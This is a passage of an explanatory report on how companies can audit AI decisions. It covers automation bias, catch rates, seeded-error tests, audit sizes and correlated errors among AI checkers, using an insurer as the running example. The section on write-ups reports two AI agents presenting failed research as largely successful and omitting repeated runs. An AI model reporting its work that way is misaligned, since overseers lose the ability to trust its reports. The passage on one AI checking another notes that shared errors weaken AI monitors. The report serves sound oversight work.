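Not all studies find that people defer to AI so readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers with no stake in the outcome tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found either much weaker bias or none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

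*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were evidently not copying what the chatbot wrote. The comparison can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in the chatbot's output.

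Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change the answer. In the easier rounds with an AI, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university did so 9.0% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds.

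These percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, according to the study's statistical model. The difference remains after adjusting for performance in practice rounds, so something else about the cadets, perhaps their training, made them harder to mislead.

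The figures for rejecting good advice are less convincing. The paper describes an analysis of only those rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine test conditions involved an AI:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice even when they were already right and kept their answer after the AI agreed. If so, the 44% figure is much too high, and we can't tell from the study which mistake is more common.

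People sometimes reject good advice, and it can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people worry about how relying on AI makes them look. Participants with that worry followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, yet replaced its advice with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

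The insurer's handlers are doing a real job they know, so they may be harder to mislead than online workers. But four people now do the work of thirteen, and some of them have never done it without the system. The published studies don't establish their catch rate.

### Why the override rate misleads

Consider two companies that each make 100,000 decisions with AI and have people review every one. Both boards see an override rate of 1%.

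| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers caught | 600 | 900 |
| Sound outputs that reviewers overturned | 400 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that got through | 1,400 | 100 |

Company A's record is even worse than the last row suggests, because a reviewer who overturns a sound output also creates a wrong decision. Including those brings the total to 1,800 wrong decisions at A and 200 at B. Without reviewers, A would have made 2,000, so its reviewers' 1,000 changes removed a net 200 errors.

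The override rate mixes three quantities. Write *e* for the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate, and *f* for the share of sound outputs that reviewers overturn. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

For A this is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.0041 = 1%, and for B it is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.0010 = 1%. A board that knows only the total rate can't work out the three parts, so it can't tell why the rate changes. If the rate halves over a year, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

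A minimum override rate would make things worse, because handlers short of their quota at the end of the month would overturn some sound recommendations to reach it.

### Human review that exists only on paper

Boards also hear that a person reviews every decision. The insurer can say this truthfully, since its log contains a handler's click for each claim. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Their perspective article presents no new data and does not estimate how many companies have the problem, but its description is precise enough to test against.

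The reviewer needs enough time and expertise, the original evidence, the authority to change the outcome, and protection from punishment for doing so. At the insurer, a board member or auditor could see most of this by sitting beside a handler for an hour. They could check whether the handler opens the original invoice or only the system's summary, and whether the handler can overturn a recommendation without a manager's approval. If overturning takes ten minutes and a written explanation while approving takes one click, the screen's design favours approval.

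Beck and colleagues tested what happens when rejecting an AI's answer takes a little more work than accepting it. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called the AI's answer wrong. The extra work made them flag fewer answers. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers, and overall accuracy did not fall. One way to make the effort more equal is to ask handlers for a short reason in their own words for approvals as well as changes, at least on large claims.

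Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and that people are poor at long spells of passive monitoring. They argue that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In their hiring example, appointing two overseers created a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company may have legal as well as practical reasons to check whether its oversight works.

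Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average review time per case, the rates of overrides and escalations, and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. Only the last metric directly measures whether the review works.

### The precedent from airport security

Airport screeners face an extreme form of the problem of rare errors. They look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that targets are hard to find partly because they are rare.

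Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it to keep screeners alert and to identify those who miss too much.

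The researchers also had screeners rate a representative sample of the images, and the screeners thought about 24% looked artificial. A screener who can recognise a fake will find it more easily than a real bomb, so the airport's results will overstate how well its screeners detect real bombs. A company that plants errors among its AI outputs has to make sure reviewers can't recognise them as planted.

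### Running a seeded error test

The insurer should base the planted errors on ones its system has made. It can start with the 20 errors it found when it ran the system on 400 recent claims, and add others from appeals and complaints. For each planted case, an experienced handler takes a closed claim with a known right answer and attaches a wrong recommendation, written as fluently as the system's own. Some cases should test whether reviewers notice omissions, such as a missing warning about a forged receipt.

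A test's catch rate can depend more on the mix of errors than on the reviewers. Suppose the handlers catch 82% of simple slips and 31% of errors that require understanding to detect, the same rates as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They would catch 72% of the errors in a test with 80 simple slips and 20 harder errors, but 41% if those numbers were reversed. The company should set the mix in advance, use it in every test, and report the catch rate for each type separately.

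The test also needs to include closed claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise a handler who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for a screener, who can stop or pass either a dangerous bag or a harmless one. The insurer needs to count the same four outcomes and write down, before the test, what qualifies as catching an error. For example, a handler who replaces one wrong refusal with another hasn't caught the error.

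**Blinding.** Handlers should know that the company runs these tests, because a secret test will look like a trap when they discover it. They shouldn't know when a test is running or which claims are planted. The dates and prices in planted claims must be updated, because old ones would give the claims away, and no handler should get a claim they originally decided. Internal audit should prepare the planted claims and keep the list of them from the claims desk manager.

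Planting too many errors would also make the test unreliable. If the system already makes 500 mistakes a month, planting 100 errors among 10,000 claims raises the total by only a fifth. If it makes only five, the handlers will meet about 20 times as many errors as usual and become more alert. For a very accurate system, it is better to plant a few each month and add up the results over a year.

**Keeping the errors away from customers.** A planted claim should not be tied to a live customer. The insurer gives the closed claim a fictitious name and a hidden tag that stops the software from sending a letter or payment. At the end of each day, someone with the list of planted claims checks that all of them have been removed. The tag should also keep these claims out of the financial figures and out of any data the vendor uses to update its model, because the model might otherwise learn from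 the planted mistakes.

If the software can't isolate planted claims safely, the company can run the test in a separate session. The handlers will know it is a test, so the company should treat the result as the best the handlers can do.

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 60% and 78%. If they catch 14 of 20, the rate is also 70%, but the range widens to between 48% and 85%. Changes over time are harder to measure. A fall from 70 catches to 60 out of 100 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the company would need about 350 planted errors in each test, which it could reach in a year by planting 30 a month.

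A catch rate also lets the insurer estimate how many real errors it is missing. Suppose its handlers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, and a second look at last month's 300 overrides shows that 200 were right. If the handlers catch real errors at the same rate, then the system made about

200 / 0.40 = 500

errors, of which 300 got through. The margin on 40 catches is about 31% to 50%, so the total could be anywhere from 400 to 650. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If the real ones are subtler, the handlers are missing more than this. And the insurer can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, so it needs random audits of outputs to find the rest.

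The board should see the catch rate with its margin of error, the share of sound recommendations that handlers overturned, and the date of the test. The board can also look at the override rate, which may give an early sign of change.

### Remedies and their costs

When the catch rate is low, a company can do more than tell reviewers to be more careful. Researchers have tested several changes to how reviewers work, with mixed results.

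**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people rely on AI more appropriately when they form their own view before comparing it with the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to AI ones, also lists this among measures that reduce overreliance. But the order may matter less in some work. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

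The main drawback of having handlers decide claims before they see the recommendation is the extra time. About 440 of the insurer's 500 monthly errors are in its 4,000 complicated claims. At nine extra minutes per claim, using this method for the complicated claims would add 600 hours of work a month, and the team would have to grow from four people to about seven. If the catch rate on these claims rose from 40% to 70%, the handlers would find 132 more errors a month, or one for about every four and a half extra hours of work. The board can compare that with what a wrong decision costs the company and the customer. It might choose to cover only claims above a certain value.

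Asking an AI system to explain its answers is a relatively inexpensive safeguard, but the evidence that it works is poor. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of an invoice might make checking that easy, but three paragraphs of confident reasoning about the cause of water damage probably wouldn't.

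**Warnings.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on 72 doctors trained to use AI. As in the earlier trial, all could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the ratings and traffic lights from the judgments of three other AI models.

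Doctors with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or large. Everyone in the warning group saw both the general reminder and the traffic light, so the trial can't show whether the reminder helped or only the traffic light did. A company would also have to pay for the extra models and check how often they are wrong on the same cases. If the models made the same mistake, the handler would see a green light on a wrong recommendation, which might be worse than no light.

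**Withholding doubtful answers.** A system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, so that the reviewer has no weak advice to follow. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but led to more false negatives, where people missed a real problem. Reviewers may take a blank recommendation to mean that nothing is wrong. The insurer should therefore send claims with blank recommendations to an experienced handler for a full assessment, and include some blanks in its seeded tests.

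Planting errors regularly may itself help, since reviewers who expect mistakes have a reason to keep looking. Handlers learn most if the software tells them about a miss as soon as they have decided the claim, while they still remember what they looked at. However, the tests could lead them to distrust a good system. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm make errors turned against it, even though it outperformed humans. The insurer can use the correct cases in the test set to check whether handlers overturn sound recommendations more often after a few months of tests, and plant fewer errors if they do.

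## How plausible outputs hide systematic failures and how audits find them

A systematic failure can go on for months without anyone thinking to include it in a seeded error test, because each wrong output looks normal on its own. Suppose the insurer's system misreads one large builder's invoices, which appear in 200 claims a month, and wrongly recommends refusing half of those claims. On an average day, each handler sees two or three of the builder's claims among more than a hundred others. For one of them, the system wrongly recommends refusal and gives a plausible reason about earlier damage. No handler sees enough of these errors to notice a pattern, even though they make up 100 of the system's roughly 500 errors that month. Someone has to look at many claims together to find it.

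### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A system can be very accurate at predicting something other than what its users need. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 49,618 patients at one academic hospital with those patients' bills and medical records.

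The algorithm used one year's insurance records, which did not include race, to give each patient a risk score for the next year. The hospital's care programme automatically selected patients in the top 3%. For the rest of the top 45%, it asked the patients' doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

The algorithm appeared to work well. It scored patients by forecasting the cost of their care, which seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more and the programme aimed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Even a test for racial bias would have found little, because Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A director who asked whether the algorithm was equally accurate for Black and White patients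 could truthfully have been told that it was.

But cost was a poor stand-in for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that forecast cost correctly would rate Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the lower cost, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for White patients. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

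The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second outcome, the patients' health, separately for each race. Counting diagnoses is an imperfect way to measure health, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. But this would probably make the health gap between races look smaller than it is, and blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed a gap.

The doctors who reviewed the algorithm's suggestions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses.

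The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to change what the algorithm predicted from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health, leaving the rest of the model as it was. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

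The insurer could have a similar problem. Suppose its vendor trained the claims system on old decisions and counted a refusal as correct if the customer never appealed. The system would partly learn which customers don't appeal. If older customers appeal less often, it could refuse more of their valid claims, and nearly all its refusals would still stand. The insurer should ask the vendor what the system learned to predict. It should then test the system against a different measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

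### False references in a government report

Generative AI can also produce text that reads well but isn't true. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to do an independent assurance review of the IT system that automates penalties for people on income support. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 234 pages long and had the usual footnotes and reference list.

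Deloitte's report cited sources that did not exist, including two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. One of them accounted for ten references, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, which also describes a made-up quotation attributed to a judge whose name Deloitte had misspelt. Deloitte also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, using it to justify a point about software design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

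Deloitte (2025) explained the cause of the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. Near the end of the job, its staff had given AI tools the source list and draft footnotes and asked them to complete the citations in a set style. The failure was systematic because this one step put errors into many references. Staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. According to the letter, everyone on the team had taken training that covered checking AI outputs against their sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

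There had been a small warning in the week of delivery, when an email that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released listed broken links in three footnotes as "formatting issues". Links break for many reasons, so the email doesn't show that these three sources were false. But anyone who had then looked up the other references would have found some false ones.

An outside expert, the law lecturer Christopher Rudge, noticed that the report cited his colleagues' books for conclusions that their work didn't support, and he contacted the *Australian Financial Review*. On 22 August, one of its journalists sent the department a list of doubtful references, and the department demanded an explanation from Deloitte the same day.

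Correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released shows that Deloitte told the Department of Finance it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised but never mentioned AI as the cause, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. This was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary, and said the changes did not affect its findings.

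Official accounts of the episode differ. In the September letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its training and policies. In October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A director who had seen only that letter would have believed that the review process had been followed. On its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

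Checking that references exist takes little work. If one in ten is made up, looking up 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. But this check could miss a real article that contradicts the sentence citing it, so someone also has to read the sources.

Deloitte has had similar trouble in another country, and so have other consulting firms. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). The next month, *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) covered false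 content in PwC's marketing reports. These cases came to light because the text was public and somebody outside could recognise the errors, but few outsiders read a company's internal memos.

### Write-ups that leave things out

A report can also mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better method for training AI models. Neither came close to a recent human method, but both wrote up their results as if they had largely succeeded.

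The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. In their write-ups, both agents described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of using them.

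A manager who runs a test several times and reports only the best result can make an ineffective method look like an improvement. If the method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. When an AI agent reports on a pricing trial or a marketing campaign, the company should check how many versions the agent tried in the activity log instead of relying on the write-up.

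### When one AI checks another

Careful checking takes time, so a company may have a second AI model check the first. The second model can miss the first one's errors, because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another data set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. A company that buys the two best models is therefore unlikely to get two independent opinions.

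The researchers also tried using one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Correlation puts a number on how much this weakens a second check. A correlation of 0 between two models' errors means they err independently, and 1 means they are always wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. With *k* models and an average correlation φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

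*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding models barely helps, since the formula's result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some questions were ambiguous, so some answers counted as wrong were only minority views. But the difficulty of the questions explained just 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

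Now suppose the insurer adds a second model that is also wrong on 5% of claims, and the only choices are to pay or refuse. If its errors have the same correlation with the first model's, the share of claims on which both are wrong is

0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

| Per 10,000 claims | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that a disagreement reveals | 475 | 290 |
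| Errors on which both models agree | 25 | 210 |
| False alarms, where only the second model is wrong | 475 | 290 |
| Error rate among claims on which the models agree | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A second model that reveals 290 errors a month may well be worth having, but the insurer would be wrong to count on 475 and stop checking the claims on which both models agree. The insurer's own correlation could be higher or lower than 0.39. To get a rough estimate, the insurer can run the second model on the 400 claims it has already tested and count how many of the first model's 20 errors the second one repeats.

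Larger panels have done little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only about two effective votes from 32 models when they scored answers as right or wrong. Other measures of the panel's diversity gave up to 6.5. Replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

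A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others sometimes outvoted it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 mistakes that specialised grading models had made with high confidence. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Such confident mistakes are the ones a company most needs a checker to find, but they are probably also the hardest to catch, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary errors.

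Different models can make the same omissions as well as the same errors. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models from three companies six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence couldn't show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of answers to academic prompts, but in only 7% to 18% of answers to prompts that asked for practical advice. A manager who drafts a board paper with any of these models could easily credit a new AI tool with a rise in sales that had other causes.

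Okumura also found that a follow-up asking the model to reconsider its judgment in terms of cause and effect restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. So AI checkers can help when someone tells them what to look for. Research & Development World describes another experiment in which AI review tools flagged many of the faults that human reviewers later found in research papers written by AI agents.

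The best second check uses information that the first model didn't have. For example, a library catalogue won't list an invented book, however plausible its title. The insurer could compare invoices with the builder's own records, or use ordinary software to redo the sums.

### How many cases an audit needs

In a random audit, people who know the work pick cases at random and decide each one again without seeing the system's answer, as in the insurer's test of 400 claims.

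The number of cases depends on how rare the errors are. If a fault affects a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected case, the auditor needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The builder's 100 wrong refusals are 1% of the insurer's 10,000 claims, so this gives 299 checks. But all these errors are among the builder's 200 claims, and half of those are wrong. If the auditor checks only that group, the chance of seeing an error in five claims is

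1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

A single error doesn't show that there is a common cause, so the auditor would really like to see two.

| For a 95% chance of seeing | Random checks among all claims | Random checks among the builder's claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the builder errors | 299 | 5 |
| At least two | 473 | 8 |

The same formula shows how high the error rate could still be after an audit finds no errors. If *n* random checks find none, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. That limit is about 1% for 300 checks and 10% for 30. For the insurer, a 10% error rate would mean 1,000 wrong recommendations a month. A board paper that reports a clean audit should state the number of checks and who chose the cases.

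This calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 40% of errors, as the insurer's handlers do, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the true error rate below 2.5%, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 748. The company should use its best people as auditors, which for the insurer may mean retired handlers.

**Checking group by group**

Nobody at the insurer knows in advance that one builder's claims are the problem. A stratified audit divides the cases into groups and checks some from each, so it includes that builder's claims anyway. If the insurer divides its claims by builder into 50 groups of equal size, it can check five from each group by auditing 250 claims. A purely random sample of 250 would include five of the builder's claims on average, but it might include only one or two, and it might include none from a smaller group.

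Chance can also make a healthy group look bad. The other 49 groups have an error rate of about 4%, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one of them shows two errors in its five checks. The auditor should draw another ten claims from each suspicious group before calling anyone. On average, five of the builder's ten will be wrong, compared with fewer than one of the ten from a healthy group.

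When the auditor checks some groups more heavily, the raw error rate means little. Suppose 100 checks of the builder's claims find 50 errors, and 200 checks of all the others find eight. That is 58 errors in 300 checks, or 19%. But the builder accounts for only 2% of claims, so the estimate for the whole company is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.9%

A stratified audit works only if it groups claims by a feature linked to the errors. If the system makes errors on water-damage claims from customers over 70, grouping claims by builder will spread those errors thinly over all 50 groups. The insurer can group claims differently each quarter, by cause of damage, region or size of claim. It also needs a random sample, which can include errors that don't fit any of the groups.

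### Watching for drift

Even a good audit is one of the point-in-time checks that APRA warned about, so the company also has to watch for changes between audits.

The insurer can get the quickest warning from figures it can track without knowing which decisions were right, such as the daily number of claims for each kind of damage and the share the system recommends refusing. If the refusal rate for roof claims jumps from 8% to 15% in a week, someone should look at those claims, though the cause may be harmless, such as a storm that brings in many weak claims. These figures can also miss a real problem. If a court decides that a common policy covers a kind of leak that insurers used to refuse, the claims and the refusal rate will look the same as before, but many of the refusals will now be wrong.

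Monthly random audits measure accuracy directly, but more slowly. Suppose the insurer checks 200 random claims each month. At a 5% error rate, the auditors will find ten errors on average, and an escalation trigger set at 17 will produce a false alarm about once in three and a half years. If the error rate rises to 8%, they will find 16 errors on average, so the chance of reaching 17 in any one month is only about 43%. Detection then takes a little over two months on average, by which time the system will have made about 700 extra errors. The insurer can detect the rise sooner by lowering the trigger or checking more claims, but a lower trigger causes more false alarms and more checks take more hours.

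Rerunning a fixed set of cases, such as the insurer's 400 claims, is the best way to detect a change in the model itself. The insurer should compare individual answers as well as overall accuracy, because an update could turn 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right and leave accuracy at 95%. If most of the new errors involved the same builder, the insurer would have found a systematic failure that the average had hidden. A builder with 2% of the business would account for about eight of the 400 claims, so a fault that affected half of them would produce about four new errors.

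Some systems give different answers to the same case on different days, so the insurer should run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. If the old version's two runs differ on six claims out of 400, eight changed answers after an update are little evidence that the update made a difference, but 30 are strong evidence. The insurer should also rerun the set every month, because the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. The test cannot detect changes outside the system, such as the court's decision on leaks. The system's answers would stay the same after that decision, and the insurer would have to notice that its list of right answers was out of date.

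### What outcomes, comparisons and complaints add

Companies can learn a lot from what happens after a decision, such as which borrowers repaid a lender or which claims the insurer later found to be fraudulent. But these results take months or years to arrive, and they are often missing for one type of decision. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the insurer may never discover a forged receipt in a claim it paid without investigation. To fill part of the gap, the insurer can pick some refused claims at random each month and send an engineer to inspect the damage. Companies should also check a system against an outcome other than the one it was built to predict. The health algorithm would have passed a check against costs, because costs were its target.

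Breaking the results down by age, region or ethnicity can reveal harm that an average hides, as it did for Black patients. A higher refusal rate in one region doesn't prove that the system is wrong, since that region may have more uninsured flooding. To find out, the insurer needs error rates from audited claims, and it may have too few audited claims for a small group. If it tests 20 groups at the 5% level, on average one will look unusual by chance. The insurer's records may also lack some of the characteristics that matter most, because it never asked customers about them or because the law limits what it may ask.

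The 200 claims a month that handlers decide without AI, which measure their skills, can also be compared with the claims they decide with it. Suppose handlers refuse 12% of water-damage claims when they work alone and 20% when they see the system's recommendation. The insurer would need about 130 water-damage claims decided without AI to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 40 of the monthly 200 involve water damage, this takes a little over three months. The comparison can't show which rate is right, so someone has to examine the claims. It also misses any mistakes the handlers and the system share, which are likely if the system learned from the handlers' old decisions. As the handlers lose skill, their decisions also become a worse standard for judging the system.

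Complaints cost nothing to collect, and customers sometimes know things that no auditor does. The insurer should count complaints by builder, type of damage and reason for refusal, and record how often it reverses its decision after a complaint. Suppose its handlers catch 40 of the 100 wrong refusals of the builder's claims each month, and a tenth of the other 60 customers complain. If the insurer gets 60 complaints a month in total, six of them, or 10%, involve a builder with only 2% of the claims. A clerk could notice that difference in a spreadsheet.

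But if only one wronged customer in a hundred complains, the same fault produces about one complaint every two months. Customers who receive too much money rarely write in. The people a system treats worst may also be the least likely to complain, so their low complaint rate can look like satisfaction.

These checks take less than half of one person's time, in a department that has gone from thirteen handlers to four. Reviewing the 200 random claims at twelve minutes each takes 40 hours a month. A stratified audit of 250 claims every quarter adds about 17 hours a month, and looking into complaints and changed test answers might add another ten.

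## What faster decisions do to review and board oversight

An audit of last month's claims comes too late to protect the customers who made them. To limit the damage, a company depends on reviewers who catch errors the same day and on someone with the authority to switch off a faulty system. Faster decisions weaken both safeguards, because reviewers have more outputs to check in the same working hours and the board meets on a fixed calendar while the system acts every day. Hiring more reviewers would ease the checking load but wouldn't shorten the wait between board meetings.

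### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose an AI system produces 4,000 outputs a day, and five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. The time for each output is

5 × 6 × 3,600 / 4,000 = 27 seconds

In 27 seconds a reviewer can read a recommendation and a short summary, but probably can't open an invoice and compare it with the policy. The insurer's handlers have more time, but still only three minutes.

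If the reviewers spend 40 seconds on each output, they get through 2,700 a day and the backlog grows by 1,300 a day. After ten working days it reaches 13,000, or nearly five days' work. A manager will be tempted to cut the review time, because customers complain about delays but rarely learn that a check was brief.

The company could instead check fewer outputs, but check each one properly. If a proper check takes three minutes, five reviewers can check 600 outputs a day, or 15% of the total. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, that a 27-second check catches 20% of errors, and that a three-minute check catches 60%.

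| What the reviewers check each day | Errors among those outputs | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000, for 27 seconds each | 200 | 40 |
| 600 at random, for three minutes each | 30 | 18 |
| The 600 riskiest, for three minutes each, if they contain half the errors | 100 | 60 |

Careful checks of 600 randomly chosen outputs catch fewer errors than a glance at every output. If careful checks catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they cover and glances catch 20%, selective checking catches more only when the chosen 600 contain more than a third of all errors. Random audits can show whether they do. These catch rates are invented, and a company would need to measure its own by planting known errors and testing reviewers at both speeds. If it switched to selective checking, it would also have to stop telling its board that a person reviews every output.

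In one extreme case, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software let them do this without opening the patient's file. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), one doctor could deny as many as 60,000 claims a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

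When patients sued, Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the algorithm met its health plans' requirement that a medical director decide. A federal judge disagreed in 2025, writing that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge let part of the case proceed but did not rule on whether the patients' allegations were true. The 1.2-second average doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

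### What time pressure does to judgment

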